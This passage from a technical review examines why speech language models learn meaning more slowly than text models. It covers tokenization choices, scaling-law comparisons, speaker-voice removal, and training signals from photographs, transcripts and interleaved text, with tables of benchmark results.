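Using HuBERT tokens lowered grammar and story scores by fairly similar amounts in the two studies, by 17 and 14 points in the first and 13 and 12 in the second. On the word test, however, it lowered scores by 35 points in the first study and only 12 in the second. The near-chance score therefore probably reflects the set-up more than a general inability of speech models to learn words.

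The most likely cause is the choice of tokens. *SyllableLM* used 500 clusters instead of 2,048 for its HuBERT tokens and removed consecutive repeats, which left about 20 tokens per second. Fewer clusters should make the tokens for a word more consistent. *PhonoVoxtLM* (2026) supports this, since its models with 2,000 HuBERT clusters scored 59.8% and 63.4%, between the two results in the table. But those models differed in other ways, and no study seems to have varied only the number of clusters and whether repeats are removed.

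The score also depends on whether the test words appeared in the model's training data. *Flow-SLM* (2025) notes that half of the test's vocabulary comes from LibriSpeech. In *PAST* (2025), a language model trained on LibriSpeech with HuBERT tokens scored 67.9% on words from its training vocabulary but only 55.4% on other words. With tokens from EnCodec, a codec trained only to rebuild audio, the same language model scored 56.3% on training words and 53.7% on others. Words thus seem even harder to learn from acoustic detail than from HuBERT's more phonetic tokens.

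*SyllableLM*'s main contribution is a way of cutting speech into syllable-length units. With about eight of these units per second, a model of the same size scored 72.2% on the word test, 62.4% on grammar and 71.4% on stories, though its units also came from a different speech encoder. Merging frequent sequences of HuBERT tokens made the model worse on all three tests, although merging had helped with letters and phones. Inconsistent tokens could explain this, because a tokenizer may merge the same word differently each time it occurs.

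### The gap between speech and text on matched data

Comparisons between speech and text models are often unfair because the models learn from different material. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, trained three versions of one model on the same recordings or their transcripts. One version used only text, one used only speech, and the third produced both, with the text running slightly ahead of the speech. All three started from the same small text model, and the speech versions used MIMI, the codec whose first codebook copies WavLM.

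Each version continued prompts of about three seconds. The researchers transcribed any speech in the continuations and used a large text model to measure their perplexity. The table shows the results for prompts similar to the training data, with about 10,000 hours of training speech for each version.

| Training data | Text only | Speech and text | Speech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday recordings | 30.2 | 53.0 | 186.5 |
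| Audiobooks | 36.2 | 62.3 | 160.9 |
| Web text read by synthetic voices | 31.4 | 48.3 | 230.4 |

Adding text closed most of the gap even though the speech encoder stayed the same. Transcription errors can't account for much of the difference. On everyday recordings, the text the combined model generated had a perplexity of 45.1 and the transcript of its speech had a perplexity of 53.0, so speaking and transcribing added only about 8.

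The speech-only model was nearly as good as the combined one at producing realistic sequences of sounds. Chou and colleagues measured how much the frequencies of five-phone sequences differed between generated and real speech. On everyday recordings, the difference was 0.51 for the speech-only model and 0.50 for the combined model. The speech-only model also matched the speaker's voice better. It had learned what English sounds like, but its sentences made much less sense than the combined model's.

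Besides its training, the combined model had the advantage of receiving a transcript of each prompt. Still, a comparison with a larger model suggests that the encoder makes meaning harder to learn, but not impossible. Llama-Mimi, a speech-only model that uses the same codec, has 7.5 billion weights and was trained on 240,000 hours of speech. Its perplexity was 52.6, about the same as the combined model's 52.7 on the same test, but it needed 24 times as much speech and 16 times as many weights.

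### How slowly speech models improve

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, estimated how this cost grows. They trained more than 50 models on HuBERT tokens, with up to 823 million weights, and compared them with a family of text models. Before scores approach their maximum, they follow a power law:

Q ∝ C^γ

where Q is the score on a test, C is the amount of computation used in training, and γ measures how quickly the score improves. On the grammar test, γ was 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. Ten times as much computation therefore raises the score of a text model by about 16% (10^0.066 = 1.16) and that of a speech model by about 5%. To match the gain that a text model gets from k times as much computation, a speech model needs k^(0.066/0.021), or k^3.14, times as much.

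| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Increase that speech needs to match a tenfold increase for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | 1,400 times |
| Stories, wrong ending from another story | 0.039 | 0.025 | 36 times |
| Stories, plausible wrong ending | 0.046 | 0.017 | 500 times |

Cuervo and Marxer summarise this by saying that speech models improve up to three orders of magnitude more slowly than text models. That figure applies when the text model's computation increases tenfold. To match the gain a text model gets from doubling its computation, a speech model would need to increase its own about ninefold, and the gap widens as models grow.

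These extrapolations could be too optimistic or too pessimistic about speech. Cuervo and Marxer consider them optimistic, because improvement slows as scores approach their maximum and the text models they used were probably not trained as efficiently as possible. But Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* that Cuervo and Marxer used the same training settings at every scale, which may have held back the speech models.

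Mixing speech with text can reduce the amount of training a speech model needs. In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) started from pre-trained text models and trained them on sentences that switch between spoken and written words. Their best model scored 88.3% on the easier story test after 15 billion tokens, compared with 78.0% for Cuervo and Marxer's best model after 82 billion. This comparison leaves out the computation used to train the original text model. The mixed model did no better on grammar, scoring 59.8% compared with 61.3% for Cuervo and Marxer's, probably because the story test depends more on knowledge the model can carry over from text.

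Ramapuram and colleagues trained models without a speech encoder. These models generate spectral features directly, at 80 frames per second, while the same speech written as text would take about four tokens per second. Performance improved with scale much as it does for models built on HuBERT tokens, so the encoder can't be the only obstacle. They then built a version with 16 billion weights, gave it the output of Whisper's frozen encoder as context, and trained it on tens of millions of hours of conversation. Its error was lower than the lowest they had estimated the earlier design could reach at any scale, which suggests that a better representation helps, although the new model also had much more context. It produced expressive speech in several languages but still couldn't stay coherent for long. They conclude that scaling up speech-only models further is impractical without a new representation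 or method.

A few months later, Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) reported in *GSLM2* that better speech units make a large difference. They note that speech models can need up to 10,000 times as much data as text models for similar results. Most systems take their tokens from one layer of a speech encoder, so a single set of tokens has to preserve differences between sounds and also reveal word-level and sentence-level patterns. *GSLM2* instead takes tokens from several layers of a new encoder and has the language model predict them all together.

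Higuchi and colleagues' changes narrowed the data gap by a factor of about 100 on tests of words, grammar and stories without using any text, and their largest models also beat competing systems that combine speech with text. They changed both the encoder and the language model, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Still, the result shows that much of the gap came from how earlier systems represented speech.

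## What moves an encoder towards meaning?

An encoder moves towards meaning when its training task rewards meaning and form alone isn't enough to do the task well. Developers can remove a feature that is too easy to use, such as the speaker's voice, add a target that depends on meaning, such as a photograph, or stop computing a word's vector from its spelling. Removing the voice mostly gives an encoder a cleaner representation of sound. Photographs and transcripts move it further towards meaning, but researchers have tested only the photograph-trained models with synonyms and edit distances, and have mostly judged the other methods by retrieval and task scores.

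### Removing the speaker's voice

A contrastive speech model can pick out the right candidate by its voice if the wrong ones come from other speakers, as Jacobs and Kamper's model may have done. *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning* (2019) explains that taking the wrong candidates from the same recording removes this clue, so the model has to learn about the sounds of speech instead. A model that predicts the next audio directly still has to keep information about the voice, because it needs that information to make the prediction.

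*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) reports how well a classifier identified 41 phones from the vectors of models trained with different candidates.

| Source of the wrong candidates | Phones identified |
|---|---|
| Various speakers, including the current recording | 64.6% |
| Same speaker, including the current recording | 65.5% |
| Various speakers, other recordings only | 57.3% |
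| Same speaker, other recordings only | 64.6% |

The choice of speaker made a large difference only when every wrong candidate came from another recording. Candidates from the current recording share its voice, so including them is enough to make the voice a poor clue to the right candidate.

An encoder may also separate the speaker's voice from the speech sounds without being trained to. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) found that the two occupy directions at right angles to each other. In principle, a developer could then remove the voice from the encoder's output vectors and lose little information about the sounds.

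Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *ContentVec*, used three methods to remove information about the speaker's voice from HuBERT's vectors. They converted the training recordings to one person's voice before computing the cluster labels, so the labels contained little information about the speaker. They also made two altered copies of each recording by shifting its pitch and vocal-tract resonances, and trained the encoder to give both copies similar vectors. Finally, they gave the part of the model that predicts the labels a separate description of the speaker, so the encoder didn't have to provide one.

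The table compares error rates with those of a HuBERT model that had an extra round of training but none of these changes. In the sound tests, the model must match a sound to one of two words that differ by one phoneme.

| Test | HuBERT, extra round | ContentVec |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds, same speaker | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| Sounds, different speakers | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Real or invented word | 34.0% | 33.3% |
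| Grammar | 44.4% | 44.0% |

Errors fell by 12% to 15% on the sound tests, but by only about 2% on words and 1% on grammar. Qian and colleagues think the gains on words and grammar are smaller because those tests also depend on the language model. Another likely reason is that a cleaner record of the sounds in "dog" still doesn't show that a dog is like a puppy. Intent classification improved from 98.3% to 99.1%, but Choi and colleagues warned about scores like this, since their bag of words got every spoken command right.

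ContentVec's gains come with a loss of information about the speaker. Accuracy at identifying speakers fell by as much as 36%, and accuracy at identifying accents also dropped sharply. ContentVec was also worse than HuBERT at finding a spoken query in a set of recordings, and the researchers acknowledge a slight loss of content.

A model is especially likely to rely on the speaker's voice when it has to summarise a whole recording. SD-HuBERT, a version of HuBERT, learns to sort whole utterances into categories of its own. *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (Komatsu, Kawakita and colleagues, 2026) found that knowing an utterance's category removed 61% of the uncertainty about who was speaking.

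Their own model works on two-second chunks of speech. It receives a recording altered to sound like a speaker of the other sex and learns to match the vectors that a slowly updated copy of itself produces for the original recording. The researchers then cut the speech into roughly syllable-length pieces and cluster them into tokens. Altering the voice changed 16.6% of HuBERT's tokens and 19.4% of SD-HuBERT's, but only 7.7% of those from the new model's final version.

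More consistent tokens gave only a small benefit, although they should make words easier for a language model to learn. Using these tokens, a language model with 85 million weights scored 64.3% on grammar and 71.1% on the easier story test, while the version of SyllableLM with about six units per second scored 62.9% and 70.2%. On the test of real and invented words, the model scored 68.3%, below SyllableLM's 72.1%. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that better syllable tokens may not preserve the small differences in sound that separate a word from a non-word.

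Voice alteration also accounts for only part of the improvement in consistency. Removing it from a related version of the model raised the share of changed tokens from 11.9% to 13.9%, still below HuBERT's 16.6%.

To learn to ignore how a word sounds, an encoder needs examples of words that sound different but mean the same thing. Altering voices or masking the input can't provide such examples.

### Learning from photographs

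Photographs are one source of such examples. A picture described with the word "puppy" probably looks much like one described with "dog", and neither looks much like a picture of someone digging. A model that has to predict the picture from the description will therefore make much larger errors if it treats "dog" and "dig" alike than if it treats "dog" and "puppy" alike.

Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016), in *From phonemes to images*, trained a network on the captions of a large collection of photographs. They converted each caption to a string of phonemes and removed the spaces, so the network also had to learn where words begin and end. The network processed the string one phoneme at a time through three layers, then predicted the vector that an image classifier had produced for the photograph.

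To test the network, they gave it single words and compared the cosine similarities of its vectors with human ratings for 3,000 word pairs. They also correlated the similarities with the edit distance between the words' phonemes. A negative correlation with edit distance means similar-sounding words get similar vectors.

| Model and layer | Human ratings, all words | Human ratings, frequent words | Edit distance |
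|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes, layer 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.30 |
| Phonemes, layer 2 | 0.21 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| Phonemes, layer 3 | 0.28 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Whole words | 0.48 | 0.60 | Not reported |

The human ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with edit distance, so an encoder that arranged words purely by sound would score about 0.08 on the ratings. The first layer scores barely higher. The third layer scores 0.28, which is far too high to come from sound alone. Its vectors still follow sound about twice as closely as human judgements do, so the network kept some information about form.

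The whole-word model starts with known word boundaries and a separate lookup vector for each word. These advantages helped less on the training task than on the ratings. When the researchers used captions to search 5,000 photographs, the right one was in the top five 18.0% of the time with phonemes and 20.5% with whole words. A network can apparently find the right picture almost as often even when its vectors for single words reflect meaning much less accurately.

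*Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal* (Chrupała, 2017) extended the method from phonemes to audio and again found that higher layers tend to hold richer information about meaning. *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała, 2017) then examined that model with more careful controls. The model's training loss pulls a spoken caption's vector towards the vector of its own photograph and pushes it away from the vectors of other photographs. The speech was synthetic, which removes differences between voices.

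One test used three syllables at a time, such as "be", "me" and "my", and checked whether the vector for "my" was closer to that for "me", which shares its consonant, than to that for "be". Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose from 72% for the acoustic input to 84% in the second of five recurrent layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth and 67% in the final vector for the whole utterance. This suggests that differences between phonemes became clearer in the early layers and less clear in the later ones.

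The other test, synonym discrimination, measured whether a representation still reveals which of two synonyms a speaker used. The lower layers revealed the choice, but the final vector was much less sensitive to it, as we would expect if that vector represents what the caption describes rather than its wording.

This is one of the few direct tests with synonyms, but it needs to be paired with another test. A vector that had lost most of its detail would also fail to distinguish synonyms, and the low score on syllables shows that the final vector did lose detail. The result would be stronger if the vector did not show which of two synonyms a caption contains but still distinguished "dog" from "dig".

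Photographs teach some kinds of meaning much better than others. A review of such models, *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026), describes one trained on English that attended mainly to nouns and rarely to adjectives, prepositions or words like "the". A photograph probably can't teach a model the meaning of "although". But spoken captions don't have to be transcribed, so the method can be used for languages with no writing system.

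### Learning from transcripts

Text encoders already place many sentences by meaning, and a speech encoder can learn to copy them. Khurana, Laurent and Glass (2022), in *SAMU-XLSR*, started with XLS-R, one of the speech models that Choi and colleagues tested, and added a layer that combines its frames into one vector per sentence. The target was the vector that LaBSE, a text encoder for 109 languages, produced for the sentence's transcript. The loss is the cosine distance

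L = 1 − cos(speech vector, transcript vector)

The researchers kept LaBSE frozen because it already gave similar vectors to a sentence and its translations, and further training on this loss would have done nothing to preserve that similarity. For the first 10,000 steps, they trained only the new output layer, similar to the head-first method that protects a pre-trained encoder from distortion.

The training data contained speech and transcripts in 25 languages but no translations, yet the encoder learned to match translations. If LaBSE places "the dog is asleep" next to "le chien dort", moving the English recording towards its English transcript also moves it towards the French sentence.

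To test this, Khurana and colleagues used the encoder to find the written translation of a spoken sentence. The first column below shows results for 19 languages, with a search through 1.6 million English sentences, and the second shows results for English speech and 15 target languages.

| Method | Speech to English text | English speech to other text |
|---|---|---|
| SAMU-XLSR | 76.8% | 89.7% |
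| Speech recogniser, then LaBSE | 71.7% | 90.1% |
| Correct transcript, then LaBSE | 85.2% | 96.4% |

Apart from names and shared vocabulary, a sentence and its translation sound different, so an encoder that captured only sound would fail this test. Passing it is therefore better evidence that an encoder captures meaning than a score on spoken commands. But the wrong answers were mostly unrelated sentences, and a rough idea of the topic might be enough to reject many of them. SONAR's harder test, with altered copies of the right translation, would be stronger evidence, as would a test with pairs of recordings that differ only in one word, such as "dog" and "dig".

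The middle row helps show where the meaning comes from. A recogniser that only transcribes the words, followed by LaBSE, did about as well overall as SAMU-XLSR. SAMU-XLSR did clearly better where the recogniser was poor, as with Chinese (78.6% to 55.4%) and Japanese (48.9% to 23.6%). This may be because the recogniser has to choose particular words before LaBSE can encode them, while SAMU-XLSR doesn't.

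The method can't do better than its teacher, LaBSE, and it needs transcribed speech. Each limit shows up in one of the two weakest languages. On Tamil, SAMU-XLSR found 42.4% of the translations, but LaBSE found only 49.2% even with correct transcripts. On Japanese, LaBSE found 83.1% with correct transcripts, so most of the shortfall came from the speech encoder, which was trained on only 27 hours of Japanese, compared with about 2,000 hours of English. Unwritten languages can't be used for this kind of training.

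In *SENSE models*, Mdhaffar, Elleuch and colleagues (2025) replaced both parts with newer models and trained on 8,250 hours of speech in 83 languages. They tested their encoder on pairs of spoken sentences that were translations of each other, so the comparison involved no text.

| Spoken sentences | SAMU-XLSR | SONAR | SENSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 94.8% | 91.9% | 96.6% |
| German to English | 90.3% | 94.2% | 94.7% |
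| Croatian to English | 55.8% | 52.2% | 96.5% |

The Croatian result is the most striking because Mdhaffar and colleagues describe the language as new to all three systems. Some of SENSE's lead over SONAR comes from SONAR's design, which has a separate speech encoder for each language, so it had to use its English one for Croatian. SENSE trailed SONAR in matching English speech to German text, scoring 86.0% against 90.3%, though SONAR's training data overlapped with that test.

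Similar training also helps with practical tasks. Laperrière, Pelloin and colleagues (2022), in *On the Use of Semantically-Aligned Speech Representations for Spoken Language Understanding*, found that replacing XLS-R with SAMU-XLSR significantly improved a system that extracts meaning from speech. *Omnilingual SONAR* uses the same training method, with squared error as the loss and a version of wav2vec 2.0 as the student. An encoder that groups words by sound can thus be a good starting point. The result depends on the teacher, since the codec MIMI, which was trained to copy WavLM, learned mostly about sound.

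If two people say the same sentence, one cheerfully and one in tears, their recordings have the same transcript and therefore the same target, so the encoder is rewarded for ignoring the difference. Two designs try to keep such information by using several teachers. *Learning Multiple Utterance-Level Attribute Representations with a Unified Speech Encoder* (2026) gives one encoder two outputs, one that copies a text encoder and one that copies a speaker-recognition model. *Learning Speech Attribute Representations via Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2026) adds teachers for language and emotion. There are only 93 hours of recordings for emotion, compared with about 8,200 hours for the other properties.

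### Adding text to the language model's input

Developers can also leave the speech encoder unchanged and help the language model learn what the encoder's tokens mean by mixing them with text in its training data, as Maimon and colleagues did. After "she took her", the model might get the speech tokens for "dog" and then the written words "for a walk". The model has already learned how the written word "dog" is used, and it can predict "for a walk" well only if it treats the spoken word in much the same way.

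Like Maimon and colleagues, Komatsu and colleagues found a gain on stories but not on grammar. Their largest model, with 7 billion weights, started from a text model and was trained on interleaved text and syllable tokens. It scored 85.4% on the easier story test, against 71.1% for their small speech-only model. On grammar it scored 63.2%, slightly below the small model's 64.3%, and the two scored almost the same on real and invented words. The larger size and additional data may explain part of the gain on stories. Training on text can't restore distinctions between sounds that the tokens have lost.

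*TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses text more directly. The system transcribes the user's speech and computes one audio vector for each text token. The language model receives the sum of the two at each position, so its input is the same length as the transcript. The text token supplies the word, while the audio vector adds how the person said it.

The system answered 56.3% of 300 spoken questions correctly, three questions fewer than a text model of the same family that received them in writing (57.3%). A second version, trained differently to follow instructions, scored 53.0%. Other systems lose more accuracy when they add speech. Moshi, for example, keeps 83% of its text model's accuracy, though the comparison is rough because the underlying models and prompts differ.

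These scores are weak evidence of whether the audio vectors represent meaning, because the text tokens already supply it. TASTE2 avoids the problem of a sound-based encoder by getting meaning from a transcript instead, so the language model also receives any wrong words from the recogniser.

The audio vectors are also hard to use. The system passes them through codebooks, as a speech codec does. In a test without this step, the vectors allowed better reconstruction, but the language model could no longer predict them, and its accuracy on the text tokens fell from 38.7% to 9.2%. Even with the codebooks, control over tone of voice was poor. Human raters gave the main version 4.15 out of 5 when it was asked to speak fast, but 1.67 when it was asked to sound happy and 1.17 when it was asked to sound afraid. Replies began an average of 2.7 seconds after the user stopped talking.

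### Separating spelling from use

*Spell Once, Summon Anywhere* (Mielke and Eisner, 2019) reverses what a character encoder does with written words. It gives each word its own vector and trains the model to predict the word's letters from that vector.

The model describes how a text could have come about in two stages. First it creates a dictionary by drawing a random vector e for each word and generating a spelling from that vector, one letter at a time. Then it writes the text by choosing one word after another, using only the vectors. The probability of the whole is

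Π p(e_w) · p(spelling of w | e_w) × Π p(word i | earlier words, e)

The first product runs over the words in the dictionary and the second over the positions in the text. Training looks for vectors that make the total as high as possible. The part of the model that builds sentences receives no letters, so "dog" and "dig" affect it only through their vectors.

Spelling still has some influence, because a vector that helps to predict its word's letters raises the first product. But each word's spelling adds only one term to that product, while every occurrence of the word in the text adds a term to the second. The vector of a word that occurs a thousand times therefore depends mostly on how the word is used, and spelling matters more for a word that occurs once. This is sensible, since spelling is only a weak clue to meaning. The per-word correction of Jozefowicz and colleagues also let each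 word's vector depart somewhat from its spelling, but it started from a vector built from letters.

The same spelling component can write words that aren't in the dictionary. When the sentence model predicts an unknown word, the component generates letters from the sentence model's current state. In a context that needs a past-tense verb, it is more likely to generate a word like "caged" than "furry" or an unpronounceable string. Given the vector for "grounded", the trained component produced "stipped", and given the one for "valuables", it produced "migrations". The vectors evidently contain a word's grammatical category and the endings that go with it.

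Mielke and Eisner compared their model with a character model and a subword model on Wikipedia text. They scored the models in bits per character, which measures the average uncertainty about the text, so lower is better.

| Words in the development text | Characters | Subwords | Two-stage model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the training text | 3.89 | 4.01 | 4.00 |
| Seen fewer than 100 times | 2.08 | 1.70 | 1.64 |
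| Seen 100 times or more | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| All words | 1.74 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

On the separate test text, the two-stage model's total was 1.455, slightly better than the subword model's 1.468 and far better than the character model's 1.775. Its advantage was concentrated in rare words. In other languages the subword model was at least as good, and it was clearly ahead in German, Czech, Finnish and Russian. The researchers had not adjusted their settings for those four languages, in which many words are built from parts that a subword model can reuse.

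The gain seems to come from giving the component that spells unknown words more examples to learn from, not from letting spelling shape the vectors. When Mielke and Eisner removed spelling's influence on the vectors, the test score rose only from 1.455 to 1.462. When they kept that influence but used a separate component to spell unknown words, the score rose to 1.469.

All of this measures prediction, and Mielke and Eisner didn't test whether synonyms end up closer together than lookalikes. Their design makes this possible by removing the shared weights that tie "dog" to "dig", but whether it happens depends on what the sentence model learns. The lookup vectors that Edman and colleagues tested also lacked these shared weights, yet they hardly grouped synonyms. For speech, the closest design is Jacobs and Kamper's use of clusters with Skipgram, where a cluster takes the place of a dictionary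 entry.

The model loses much of a character encoder's ability to interpret new words, because after generating an unknown word, the sentence model continues with the same vector whatever the word was. If "definately" isn't in the dictionary, the model can't use its letters to predict what comes next, and it treats a second occurrence as another new word.
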